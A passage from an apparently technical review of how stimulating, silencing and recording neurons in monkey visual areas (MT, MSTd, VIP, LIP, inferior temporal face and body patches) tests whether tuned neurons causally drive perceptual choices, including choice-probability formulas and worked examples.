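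Stimulating one site with an index of 0.37 had the same effect as adding 38.7 points of coherence. Stimulating another site in the same monkey, with an index of 0.87, had no significant effect. The same pattern held across all the sites in two of the monkeys, but not in the third.

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between disparity index and bias | Average threshold without stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
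| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5% |
| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −0.03 | 16.1% |

In monkeys S and T, disparity tuning accounted for 48% and 27% of the variation in the size of the bias, even though depth was irrelevant to the task. In a separate set of 571 recordings, DeAngelis and Newsome found no significant relationship between disparity tuning and the strength or sharpness of direction tuning, which is evidence against the explanation that disparity-tuned sites are worse at signalling direction. At the stimulated sites, peak responses and the consistency of preferred directions did not explain the result either. They did not measure a full direction-tuning curve at each stimulated site, which is the remaining weakness.

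In a separate experiment, monkey T judged depth instead of direction, and stimulation had larger effects at sites with stronger disparity tuning. Stimulating these sites could therefore change behaviour, even though it had little effect on judgements of direction.

The sites therefore resembled U1 and U2 in the three-unit model, which had similar tuning but different readout weights. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that monkeys S and T learned to rely on columns that respond well at any depth, because they could then use the same columns throughout the experiment. Monkey R seems to have used the disparity-tuned columns as well. Its lower threshold fits this explanation, since it could draw on more neurons, but one monkey's better performance could have many other causes.

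Alternatively, the two types of column may send their outputs to different places. DeAngelis and Newsome consider this less likely, because monkey R's brain would then have to be wired differently from the others'. They did not trace the connections, so they could not rule it out.

The effect of stimulating a site could also depend on the visual stimulus. One site preferred a disparity of 0.1 degrees, and with dots at that disparity, stimulation was equivalent to 17 points of coherence. The effect vanished when the researchers moved the dots to −0.5 degrees and returned at the same size when they moved them back. A readout with fixed weights, like the one in the three-unit model, cannot easily explain this change.

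Across 65 sites where stimulation had a significant effect at one or both tested disparities, the effect tended to depend more on depth at sites with stronger disparity tuning, but the correlation was only 0.37. Some of the scatter may come from testing the two disparities in separate blocks of trials, because stimulation effects often weaken over time. Keeping the depth constant within each block may also have made it easier for the monkeys to rely on the appropriate columns.

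### Tasks that need direction and depth together

In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) used a task that requires information about both direction and depth. (V5 is another name for MT.) Their monkeys saw two transparent sheets of dots moving in opposite directions, which together look like a rotating cylinder. The cylinder appears to turn anticlockwise if the nearer dots move right and clockwise if the farther dots do, so extra rightward motion alone would favour neither rotation.

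The researchers stimulated 48 sites in two monkeys. At one site, where neurons preferred rightward motion at a near depth, stimulation produced more anticlockwise choices. At another site in the same monkey, where neurons preferred rightward motion at a far depth, it produced more clockwise choices. The effect therefore depended on the combination of preferred direction and depth. Stimulation significantly shifted choices at 16 of 28 sites in one monkey and 15 of 20 in the other, mostly in the direction predicted by the neurons' responses to the cylinder. Across all 48 sites, the median shift was 0.38 times the monkey's threshold.

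Krug and colleagues then reanalysed their data to compare them with an earlier study in which monkeys judged only depth. The typical shift was about twice as large in the cylinder task, at 0.42 of the threshold compared with 0.22. Krug and colleagues suggest that fewer neurons are useful for judging the cylinder, so the same current reaches a larger share of them. They also acknowledge that differences between the monkeys or in the choice of sites could have contributed.

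Stimulating disparity-tuned sites therefore had little effect when two of the monkeys judged direction, but stimulating similar sites had clear effects when other monkeys judged the cylinder. This makes sense if the readout depends on the task. Krug and colleagues did not stimulate sites without disparity tuning, so their experiment does not show that those sites were unimportant for judging the cylinder.

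Stimulating neurons tuned to a stimulus does not always bias judgements about it. Cicmil and Krug report that when Uka and DeAngelis stimulated disparity-tuned MT sites, this biased a coarse judgement of whether dots were nearer or farther than the point the monkey was fixating. It did not bias a fine judgement of whether a patch was nearer or farther than the ring around it, although some MT neurons were sensitive enough to explain the monkey's accuracy in that task too. Stimulation apparently had no effect on the fine judgement because MT neurons mostly signal depth relative to the fixation point, whereas the task required depth relative to the ring.

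Cicmil and Krug also warn that negative results are rarer in the literature because they are harder to validate. The published record may therefore overstate how often stimulation changes judgements in line with a site's preference.

### Roll perception in area MSTd

MSTd, the dorsal part of the medial superior temporal area, lies next to MT. Many of its neurons respond to optic flow, the pattern of visual motion produced when an animal moves. In *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these neurons contribute to the perception of roll, which is rotation around the line of sight. Two monkeys reported whether a display indicated clockwise roll, anticlockwise roll, leftward motion or rightward motion.

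More than half of the recorded sites were tuned to both roll and sideways motion. Neighbouring sites had similar preferences, but only up to about 200 µm apart. The researchers stimulated with 20 or 40 µA and used two versions of the task. In the fine version, they added a small amount of roll to an expanding pattern. In the coarse version, they showed pure rotation at low coherence.

| Area and judgement | Experiments | Significant shifts | Significant shifts towards the preferred direction |
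|---|---|---|---|
| MT, direction of dots | 62 | 30 | 29 (97%) |
| MSTd, roll, fine version | 130 | 56 | 36 (64%) |
| MSTd, roll, coarse version | 114 | 60 | 42 (70%) |

The average shift was in the expected direction, which supports Li and colleagues' claim that roll signals in MSTd contribute to perception. But about a third of the significant shifts went the other way. A site's preference therefore predicted the direction of the shift less reliably in MSTd than in MT, where the prediction was almost always right when stimulation had an effect.

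The sites' exact preferences explain some of the difference. Stimulation tended to produce the expected shift at sites that preferred nearly pure rotation, and more often produced the opposite shift at sites whose preferred pattern was close to the neutral reference. Stimulating sites with a higher d′ for the two directions also tended to produce larger shifts, although the published comparison uses only the size of each shift, not its direction. A score based on the distinction the monkey has to make therefore helped predict the size of the effect.

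Stimulation also lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that the current spread to neighbouring clusters with different preferences and added noise, and that the drop might also indicate that the area is necessary. But they point out that the monkeys might have felt the current and become distracted. Inactivating the area would test necessity better.

### Lesions, suppression and recovery

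In 1988 Newsome and Paré used the toxin ibotenic acid to destroy small parts of MT in monkeys trained on the random-dot task. A single injection usually destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The day after an injection, one monkey's thresholds for judging direction were three to eight times as high as before, so a threshold of 6% coherence would have risen to between 18% and 48%.

Thresholds rose only in the half of the visual field opposite the damaged hemisphere, which is the half that its MT represents. The same monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes at the same low contrasts, in the same part of the visual field. A general loss of attention or motivation would also have affected these other judgements. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

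As Newsome and colleagues recognise, the lesions alone do not show what MT contributes. MT might only supply a steady drive to another area that contains the directional signals, much as U3 supplied a baseline in the three-unit model. The stimulation results make this unlikely, because stimulating sites 250 µm apart biased choices in opposite directions, which a general increase in drive would not do.

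With daily practice, the monkey with the small lesion recovered completely within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere. That monkey's thresholds stayed higher than before the lesion, but by less than in the first week. Other pathways must therefore be able to partly compensate for the loss of MT, so MT is necessary for the best performance on this task but not for all motion perception.

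In 2018 Fetsch and colleagues used light to silence small groups of MT neurons, on roughly the same spatial scale as microstimulation. Suppressing neurons with similar direction preferences biased the monkeys' choices away from the preferred direction and changed their confidence in those choices. But the effect weakened within tens of minutes in each session, and it was small when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than about a third of a second.

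Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later stages of processing adjusted how they used the signals from MT. The fading makes negative results harder to interpret. If a researcher averaged the results over a long session, or used only long displays, the neurons could seem unnecessary even though suppressing them had a clear effect at first.

### Training can change the role of MT

Learning another task can have a much larger effect. In 2008 Chowdhury and DeAngelis reported that inactivating MT severely impaired monkeys' coarse judgements of depth. After they trained the monkeys on a fine depth task, inactivating MT no longer impaired the coarse judgements, although the disparity tuning of MT neurons had not changed in a way that could explain the difference.

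Liu and Pack (2017) found a similar result for motion. Inactivating MT either severely impaired monkeys' judgements of direction or had little detectable effect, depending on the monkeys' recent training. The analysis suggested that training had changed how much the monkeys relied on MT rather than on earlier visual areas.

If a neuron's causal importance changes while its tuning stays the same, no score based on tuning alone can explain the change, so something else must differ, such as the readout or the availability of another source of the same information. Cicmil and Krug describe a recording study that fits this explanation. As monkeys became more sensitive to weak motion, responses to motion changed in the lateral intraparietal area, which links vision to eye movements, but not in MT.

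The inactivation results could mean that later stages have stopped using MT, or that they still use it but another area can provide the same signal when MT is silenced. In the second case, MT would be like one of the identical twins in the three-unit model. Stimulating MT before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations, because a bias towards the stimulated neurons' preference after training would show that later stages still use their signals.

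The classic MT results also depend on training. The monkeys had practised the random-dot task extensively, and the experimenters matched the dots' position, speed and direction to the neurons at each site. Newsome and colleagues chose these conditions to give MT the best chance of influencing the judgement, and note that their results do not imply most motion perception depends on MT. An untrained monkey watching an ordinary scene might rely on the same neurons much less.

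## Neurons that predict a choice without causing it

Stimulating or silencing cortex is difficult, so physiologists have often looked for signs of a causal role in recordings alone. The best-known sign is choice probability, which measures how well fluctuations in a neuron's firing predict an animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Because choice probability relates firing to behaviour, it seemed to give evidence of causation that tuning, which relates firing only to the stimulus, could not. Parker and Newsome made a link between firing and choice one of their seven criteria.

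### What choice probability measures

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, analysed 299 direction-selective MT neurons in four monkeys that were judging the direction of moving random dots. When the motion is weak, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials. The researchers grouped the trials by answer and compared the neuron's firing between the groups using choice probability. This is the chance that a spike count drawn at random from trials where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction is higher than one drawn from trials where it chose the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 means the firing does not help to predict the choice, and a value of 1 means the choice can always be predicted from the firing.

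The average was about 0.55, and the neurons fired about 7% more on trials when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only 25% to 29% of neurons, depending on the stimulus, had a value significantly different from 0.5, but about 85% of those values were above 0.5.

Random dots differ slightly from trial to trial, so a chance excess of motion in the neuron's preferred direction could have influenced both the neuron and the monkey. Britten and colleagues tested this by showing exactly the same dots every time, which made no detectable difference to the average choice probability. The average fell slightly below 0.5 when they moved the dots out of the neuron's receptive field. It also fell, but stayed above 0.5, when they kept the dots in place and had the monkey judge motion along an axis roughly at right angles to the preferred one. The difference in firing between the two choices appeared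 within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas a signal sent back from the decision should have grown as the monkey made up its mind.

Britten and colleagues concluded that signals from MT neurons probably contribute to the decision. But a neuron that contributes nothing could pass all these tests if its firing fluctuates with that of neurons that do contribute. Its choice probability would appear just as early and would also fall when the dots appeared outside its receptive field. The monkey would then rely on neurons with other receptive fields, which probably share less of its variability.

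### Noise correlations and readout weights

The noise correlation between two neurons is the correlation between their trial-to-trial fluctuations while the stimulus stays the same. In 2013 Haefner and colleagues worked out how choice probability depends on noise correlations and readout weights. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, restate and extend the result. If the animal makes both choices equally often, and the neuron's response and the decision signal have a joint normal distribution, then

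$$CP_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\rho_i}{\sqrt{2-\rho_i^2}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\pi}\,\rho_i$$

Here ρ_i is the neuron's choice correlation, meaning the correlation between its response and the decision signal. If the decision signal is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, then

$$\rho_i = \frac{(\Sigma w)_i}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\; w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

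where w is the list of readout weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' noise and Σ_ii is the variance of neuron i. The top of the fraction adds up the neuron's covariance with every neuron, including itself, multiplied by that neuron's weight. A neuron's own weight is therefore only one term among many.

Suppose that neurons R and B both have a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5, and that the brain reads out only R, so the weights are 1 and 0. R's choice correlation is 1, and so is its choice probability. B's choice correlation is 0.5, which gives

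$$CP_B = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.75}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

B predicts the choice far better than the average MT neuron, but silencing or driving it would not change the choice. B might also be tuned to the stimulus. If it is half as sensitive as R, the optimal readout gives it a weight of exactly zero, because B adds no information about the stimulus beyond what R provides.

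R's choice probability is much higher than B's with only two neurons, but the difference almost disappears in a large pool. The formula gives the following values when the brain averages 100 neurons with equal variances, every pair has the same noise correlation, and a bystander outside the pool has that correlation with each neuron in it.

| Noise correlation | Choice probability of a neuron in the pool | Choice probability of the bystander |
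|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

An experimenter could not tell the bystander from a contributing neuron in the last row without an enormous number of trials.

Britten and colleagues also found that neurons more sensitive to weak motion tended to have higher choice probabilities. The correlation between choice probability and threshold was −0.33, though the relationship was strong in two monkeys and absent in the other two. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the readout is the best possible linear one, every neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's own threshold, even for a neuron with a weight of zero, such as B. The pattern is therefore evidence that the whole readout is efficient, but it does not show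 which neurons the brain reads or whether it gives more weight to the most sensitive ones.

Choice probabilities can still carry some information about the readout. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, studied "opposite" cells in MSTd, the motion area next to MT. These neurons prefer one direction of self-motion when the monkey sees it in optic flow and a very different direction when the inner ear's balance organs sense it. Their choice probabilities tend to be above 0.5 when the monkey judges its heading (direction of travel) from the inner ear, but below 0.5 when it judges from vision.

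Gu and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons in two equal pools. In one model, the decision did not use the opposite cells, but those cells shared noise with neurons that it did use. In the other, the two pools shared no noise, and the decision used the opposite cells according to their inner-ear preference. Both models reproduced the pattern. The second model better matched other features of the recordings and of the monkeys' behaviour, so Gu and colleagues argue that the readout matters as well as the noise. To make this argument, they needed detailed knowledge of the noise correlations, which most studies of choice probability lack.

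### Signals that come back from the decision

Chicharro and colleagues point out that the link between choice correlation and choice probability holds whatever the source of the correlation. Only the version with readout weights assumes that signals travel one way, from sensory neurons to the decision. If areas involved in the decision send signals back, a sensory neuron's firing can reflect a choice without contributing to it.

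In the preprint *Reassessing Choice Probability*, Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026) combined 150 estimates of choice probability from 59 macaque studies. After they accounted for the neurons' sensitivity, the values were similar across most tasks and areas, though lower in the primary visual cortex (V1) and higher when the stimulus could be seen in two ways. The values also depended on how long the stimulus lasted, which the researchers take as evidence against models with no feedback. The early onset that Britten and colleagues observed makes feedback unlikely to explain the whole effect in MT, but feedback could still contribute later in the trial.

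### Heading judgements and the ventral intraparietal area

Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), in the parietal lobe, predict a monkey's choices about its heading, but silencing VIP has no measurable effect on those choices. VIP neurons respond to both visual and inner-ear signals about heading, as MSTd neurons do, and they predict the choices better than MSTd neurons. If choice probability measured causal weight, silencing VIP should impair the monkey's performance more than silencing MSTd.

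In 2016 Chen, DeAngelis and Angelaki used muscimol to inactivate VIP in both hemispheres of monkeys that were judging their heading. They found no deficit, whether the monkeys relied on vision or on the inner ear. The method and task could reveal a deficit, because muscimol raised thresholds when they injected it into the parietoinsular vestibular cortex, and other experimenters had already found deficits after inactivating MSTd.

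Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, offer one explanation. They separated the part of each neuron's activity that varied with the stimulus from the part that varied with the choice. Tuning in MSTd mainly reflected the stimulus, while choice signals dominated in VIP and could not be predicted from a neuron's stimulus tuning. This would make sense if VIP receives signals about the decision from elsewhere.

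VIP may still have influence despite the null result. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues combined the choice correlations with the effects of inactivation and found two readouts that could explain the data, depending on the structure of the noise. The brain gives VIP too little weight in one and too much in the other.

Silencing an area can be harmless even when the brain gives that area too much weight. Suppose that MSTd and VIP each supply an estimate of heading with independent errors, that the error variance is 1 for MSTd and 3 for VIP, and that the brain takes the plain average of the two. The variance of the average is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. Silencing VIP leaves the MSTd estimate, whose variance is also 1, so the threshold stays the same. Silencing MSTd leaves a variance of 3, which raises the threshold by 73%. The choice correlation is 0.87 for the VIP estimate and 0.5 for the MSTd estimate.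 These results match the experimental pattern, even though VIP has half the weight in every decision.

Stimulating an area could distinguish these possibilities, because it should bias choices strongly if the area is overweighted. According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* (2018), Yu and Gu found that microstimulation of MSTd, but not of VIP, significantly affected heading judgements. This suggests that VIP has a small weight, unless neurons with different preferences are too mixed there for a current to favour one heading. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* (2020) treats VIP's causal role as unresolved, because an earlier study had supported one.

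### Parietal inactivation in monkeys, rats and mice

The most disputed case is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where many neurons increase their firing before an eye movement towards a particular place. When a monkey moves its eyes to report the direction of moving dots, this firing builds up gradually, and faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up evidence. Many researchers therefore considered LIP a likely place for the decision to be made.

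In 2016 Katz and colleagues recorded from MT and LIP in monkeys doing a motion task and inactivated each area with muscimol. Fluctuations in LIP firing predicted the monkeys' choices strongly, and those in MT only weakly. But inactivating MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, while inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on them, even though the drug silenced the same clusters of neurons that had predicted the choices. The LIP injections had worked, because they influenced which target the monkeys looked at when they were free to choose.

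Erlich and colleagues reported a similar result in rats in 2015. The rats heard clicks from the left and right, and earned a reward for turning to the side with more clicks. Neural activity in both the posterior parietal cortex and the frontal orienting fields tracked the accumulating evidence. Inactivating the frontal area substantially impaired performance, while inactivating the parietal area had little effect on these decisions. Parietal inactivation did strongly affect choices that the clicks did not guide.

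Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) measured activity across much of the upper surface of the cortex in mice that turned a wheel to report which of two images had higher contrast. Activity related to the movement appeared almost everywhere, while activity related to the images appeared mainly in visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex. Silencing a site with light biased the mice's choices only if the site was in one of those two regions, and the bias was larger at sites where activity carried more information about the images.

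In mice, selectivity for the stimulus predicted which sites would affect the choice, but correlation with the movement that reported the choice did not. A neuron can become correlated with a movement after the decision, for example by receiving a copy of the motor command, but activity that distinguishes the images early in the trial could still influence the choice.

### The case for a causal role of LIP

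In 2019, Zhou and Freedman challenged the negative result for LIP. They reasoned that Katz and colleagues had concentrated on how LIP helps to decide where to look, and had not tested how it helps to evaluate the stimulus. They inactivated LIP in one hemisphere, which affects mainly the opposite half of the visual field, while monkeys judged or categorised moving dots. Either the dots or the response targets were in the affected half. Inactivation impaired decisions in both arrangements, but more when the dots were in the affected half. A null result with one arrangement may therefore not apply to another.

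In 2022 Jeurissen and colleagues inactivated LIP in one hemisphere, using either a drug or a chemogenetic method, in which neurons carry an engineered receptor that responds to a particular compound. This clearly biased the monkeys' decisions. But the bias faded during a session even though the neurons remained inactive, and it weakened over successive sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain compensated.

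Averaging over a long session can hide such an effect, as with the fading suppression of MT. Suppose that inactivation initially raises the share of leftward choices from 50% to 70%, and that this 20-point increase halves every 50 trials. The increase averages about 11 points over the first 100 trials, but only 2.9 points over a session of 500 trials, for which the standard error of the measured share is about 2.2 points. An experimenter who analysed the whole session at once would probably report no significant effect.

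The monkey has a reason to adjust because biased choices lose it rewards. Its brain could shift the criterion for answering left or right, or rely more on the other hemisphere or other areas. Self-repair in language models similarly hides the effect of an ablation, but without learning.

Katz and colleagues had considered compensation. The lack of effect was stable across trials and sessions, which makes gradual compensation less likely. Compensation could still have been complete before they began to measure, or the readout may never have depended on LIP because another area always carried the same signal.

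### How silencing can mislead

A deficit after silencing can also be misleading. In 2015 Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a skilled movement, and a brain region called Nif in songbirds that had learned a courtship song. The movements and songs deteriorated badly, yet both skills recover without further training after the same tissue is permanently destroyed.

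In the birds, the researchers traced this discrepancy to HVC, a region that controls song and receives input from Nif. Suddenly removing that input disturbed HVC's own activity. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC's activity and the song both returned to normal within days. The temporary deficit was thus an example of diaschisis and does not show that HVC needs detailed instructions from Nif to produce the song.

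An early deficit that later disappears can reflect either compensation, in which the silenced area normally drives the choice and other areas take over, or diaschisis, in which another area drove the choice all along and needs time to recover from the disruption. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two. Jeurissen and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but confirming it would require recordings from the areas that are supposed to have taken over.

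Silencing can also disturb neurons close to the target. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to suppress excitatory neurons in V1 while two monkeys detected faint striped patterns. Firing at the illuminated site fell by about a quarter. Firing also changed significantly in 214 units about 300 micrometres away, where the light did not reach.

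| Change in firing about 300 micrometres away | Share of affected units |
|---|---|
| Lower at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Higher at low contrast, lower at high contrast | 28.5% |
| Lower at low contrast, higher at high contrast | 20.1% |
| Higher at all contrasts | 8.9% |

The changes seemed to affect behaviour. In ten sessions where most of the affected units were suppressed at all contrasts, the light reduced the monkeys' detection of the faintest patterns from 19.5% to 9.3%. In the other 11 sessions, where the changes were mixed, performance did not change on average. An experimenter who recorded only at the illuminated site would have seen successful silencing in both sets of sessions.

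Andrei and colleagues infer that consistent deficits also require suppression in the surrounding tissue. The evidence for this is modest, because they divided the sessions after seeing the recordings and the deficit was barely significant (p = 0.04). The recordings are stronger evidence that "silencing a site" often silences some neurons while exciting others nearby.

The method of silencing can make an even larger difference. In *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz (2020) made inhibitory neurons in V1 sensitive to light, so that illuminating them shut down the excitatory neurons around them. In most blocks of trials, the monkeys could not detect a pattern in the affected part of the visual field even at the highest contrast the screen could show. The effect stayed strong for about 1,000 trials, and a test in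 one monkey showed no significant effect elsewhere in the visual field.

De and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies that used light to suppress neurons directly, one in MT and one in IT. Thresholds changed by about 5% in those studies and by more than 100% in theirs. De and colleagues used up to 160 milliwatts of light, against roughly 2 and 12 in the earlier studies, and a more efficient light-sensitive protein. They also stimulated inhibitory neurons, a few of which can suppress many excitatory ones. V1 is indispensable for the tasks they used, while areas further along the visual pathway may be able to compensate for one another. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, so it does not show that V1 is 20 times as important. The strong light probably also heated the tissue by several degrees, and both monkeys developed visual deficits in the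 affected region over the course of the study, possibly from heat or from repeated insertion of fibres and electrodes.

### What null and positive results support

If silencing an area has no effect on performance, the animal can do that task without the removed activity at its current stage of training. To argue that the area normally contributes little, the experimenter has to show that the silencing worked throughout the relevant tissue, that it impaired some other behaviour, and that no effect was present in the earliest trials. The experimenter should also report which effect sizes the data exclude, because a short experiment can find "no significant effect" even when the true effect is large. Silencing a likely substitute at the same time would test for redundancy. Even with these controls, measuring accuracy alone is not enough, as the averaging example with VIP and MSTd shows, so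 it would be useful to add stimulation or look for biased choices.

If silencing an area impairs performance, the area might carry the information used for the choice, or it might only keep another area working normally. As in MT, choice biases that follow the neurons' preferences are better evidence for the first possibility than a general loss of accuracy. Recordings from connected areas can show whether the silencing disturbed them. Comparison with permanent lesions can show whether the deficit lasts, but recovery from a lesion may reflect either compensation or the end of diaschisis, a disruption of areas connected to the damaged one.

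## Stimulating and silencing face patches and other selective sites in inferior temporal cortex

The face patches of inferior temporal cortex (IT) allow the same kind of test as the columns of MT, with faces in place of a direction of motion. Stimulating or silencing a face patch should change judgements of faces and leave other judgements unaffected. Experiments have confirmed the first prediction better than the second.

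### Stimulation and the report of a face

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The faces included masks and sculptures, and the other pictures included bodies seen from behind, so the monkeys could not do the task just by telling living things from artefacts.

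The researchers passed 50 µA through the electrode for 50 milliseconds at each of 86 sites. They classed 31 sites as face-selective because their d′ for faces against other objects was above 1. Stimulation significantly shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 and at one of the other 55, which had a d′ of 0.94. No site produced a significant shift towards "non-face". Every significant shift was therefore in the direction that the site's preference predicted, compared with 29 of 30 in MT.

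Sites with a higher d′ also tended to produce larger shifts. The correlation was 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is when IT neurons first respond. It was 0.54 for the next 50 milliseconds, and not significant when the current came before the visual signal reached IT. The effect was larger where sites within half a millimetre were also face-selective, presumably because the current activated more neurons with the same preference.

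The correlation of 0.64 means that d′ accounts for about 41% of the variation in the size of the shift, far more than selectivity scores explained in most of the image classifiers. But the correlation covers all 86 sites, so part of it reflects the difference between face-selective sites and the rest, and it does not show how well d′ predicts the size of the shift among face-selective sites alone.

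The lack of shifts towards "non-face" is unsurprising, because a cluster of neurons is unlikely to prefer non-faces in general. Neurons that prefer chairs, for example, would provide evidence for only one of the many kinds of object for which "non-face" was the correct answer.

### Face patches and other objects

A choice between "face" and "non-face" cannot reveal whether a patch affects the perception of other objects. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, had monkeys judge whether two pictures showed the same individual. During stimulation, two pictures of the same face seemed to show different individuals. The effect depended on stimulating the centre of a face patch, and it was larger at more face-selective sites.

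Stimulation left judgements of many other objects unchanged, but it affected judgements of some, including apples, whose shape is consistent with a face, and cartoon houses, which look somewhat like faces. More surprisingly, it also affected judgements of some objects that did not activate the patch at all.

That last result shows how stimulating and silencing the same neurons can lead to different conclusions about their role. In the three-unit model, silencing a unit that is not responding changes nothing, but stimulating it still shifts the decision if its readout weight is not zero. Stimulating a face patch can therefore distort how a monkey perceives an object that it normally recognises without using that patch.

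### A body patch with effects on houses

IT also contains body patches, which respond more to bodies than to faces or objects. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated one of these patches in two monkeys, MB and MG, expecting to change only judgements that involved bodies. Their body images showed four-legged mammals, which evoke strong responses in this patch.

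At first, the monkeys looked up to report an animal and down to report an object. As predicted, a current of 150 µA shifted their choices towards "animal" in all 31 sessions at the main sites. But when the researchers trained the monkeys to look up for faces instead, the current increased "face" choices by a similar amount, although the site in monkey MG tended to respond less to faces than to objects. Monkey MB also learned to look up for houses, and the current then increased its "house" choices.

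The first response the monkeys had learned was to look up when reporting animals, so the current might simply have triggered that habit. To test this, the researchers gave each of four categories its own target and lowered the current to 50 µA. They then tested pairs of categories, first with the targets in the same places and then with the animal and house targets swapped.

| Judgement | Effect of stimulation in MB | Effect of stimulation in MG |
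|---|---|---|
| Animal or object, up or down | more "animal" | more "animal" |
| Face or object, up or down | more "face" | more "face" |
| House or object, up or down | more "house" | not reported |
| Animal, face, house or object | more "animal", fewer "house" | fewer "animal", more "house" |
| Animal or house, original targets | none | none |
| Animal or house, targets swapped | more "animal" | more "animal" |

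A pull towards the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere would explain why the monkeys differed in the four-way task, because that side had the animal target for MB and the house target for MG. It does not explain the last two rows, where neither monkey showed any pull with the original targets and both chose "animal" more often after the swap, although their animal targets were on opposite sides.

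The effects nevertheless depended on where the researchers stimulated. When they later tested five sites in MG on the choice between animals and objects, only the original site in the body patch had an effect. A site's preference for bodies thus predicted fairly well whether stimulation there would work, although in the first experiment stimulating a body-selective site 1 millimetre from the effective one in MG had no effect. The preference predicted poorly which choices stimulation would change.

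Kumar and colleagues suggest that the current might create a faint impression of a body that combines with whatever the noisy picture shows, that it might excite fibres from a nearby face patch, or that retraining might change how later areas respond to the patch's output. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

It does raise a question about the 2006 face experiment, which found a similarly clean result but did not test other categories. Stimulating the same sites might also have changed choices between, say, houses and objects. A bias toward one side cannot explain the face result, because the face target was on the stimulated side in one monkey and on the opposite side in the other.

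### The small effect of silencing face neurons

A neuron that distinguishes faces from objects may not help distinguish one face from another. An ideal face detector would respond equally to every face, so its response would carry no information about the face's identity or sex. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, tested whether clusters of face neurons contribute to distinguishing between faces.

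Two monkeys saw a computer-generated face to the left or right of where they were looking, and reported whether it was male or female. The researchers had used a virus to make neurons in and around the middle face patch sensitive to light. On half the trials, they used light to suppress a region about 1 millimetre across, which removed about a third of the spikes that a picture normally evoked.

At face-selective sites, the light lowered accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points for faces in the opposite half of the visual field, the half that drives these neurons most strongly. It did not significantly change accuracy for faces in the other half. At less selective sites nearby, the light suppressed neurons just as well but had no significant effect on accuracy in either half. Light had no effect before the virus injection, which rules out heating as the cause.

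Muscimol silenced a region about 3 millimetres across and produced a larger deficit. After injections into the face-selective area, accuracy was about 5.5 percentage points lower for faces on the side of the visual field opposite the injection than for faces on the same side. Injections at least 2 millimetres outside the area had no detectable effect.

A 2-point loss is easy to miss in a single session. The monkeys completed about 1,600 trials per session, including roughly 400 with light and 400 without it for faces on the affected side. At an accuracy of about 86%, the difference between the two conditions would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the effect. The researchers detected the deficit by combining 17 sessions. They would probably have concluded from just one that the site did not matter.

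The size of the deficit is little guide to how much the monkeys relied on face neurons as a whole, because the light removed only some of the activity in part of one patch, and other patches and the opposite hemisphere were still working. Afraz and colleagues note that even removing or cooling large parts of IT typically lowers performance by only 10 to 15 points, though some of those studies used tasks that might not have required IT.

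Selectivity for faces predicted the deficit moderately well. Across 16 small regions, the correlation between a region's average d′ for faces and the change in accuracy was −0.57. The correlation was −0.60 when the researchers replaced d′ with a measure of how well a linear decoder could tell male from female faces using the region's activity. With only 16 regions, these two correlations are practically the same.

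The two scores suggest different explanations. Face detectors might act as a gate that lets later areas begin to analyse a face, in which case silencing them would impair every judgement about faces, whatever information the detectors carried. Alternatively, each task might depend on the neurons that carry the information it requires. Afraz and colleagues prefer the second explanation because it applies to all objects and all of IT, but acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Regions with a high d′ for faces also tended to carry more information about whether a face was male or female (r = 0.58). The correlation was only 0.25 at single recording sites, so silencing neurons chosen by their individual tuning could distinguish between the explanations.

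### Detecting faces and looking at them

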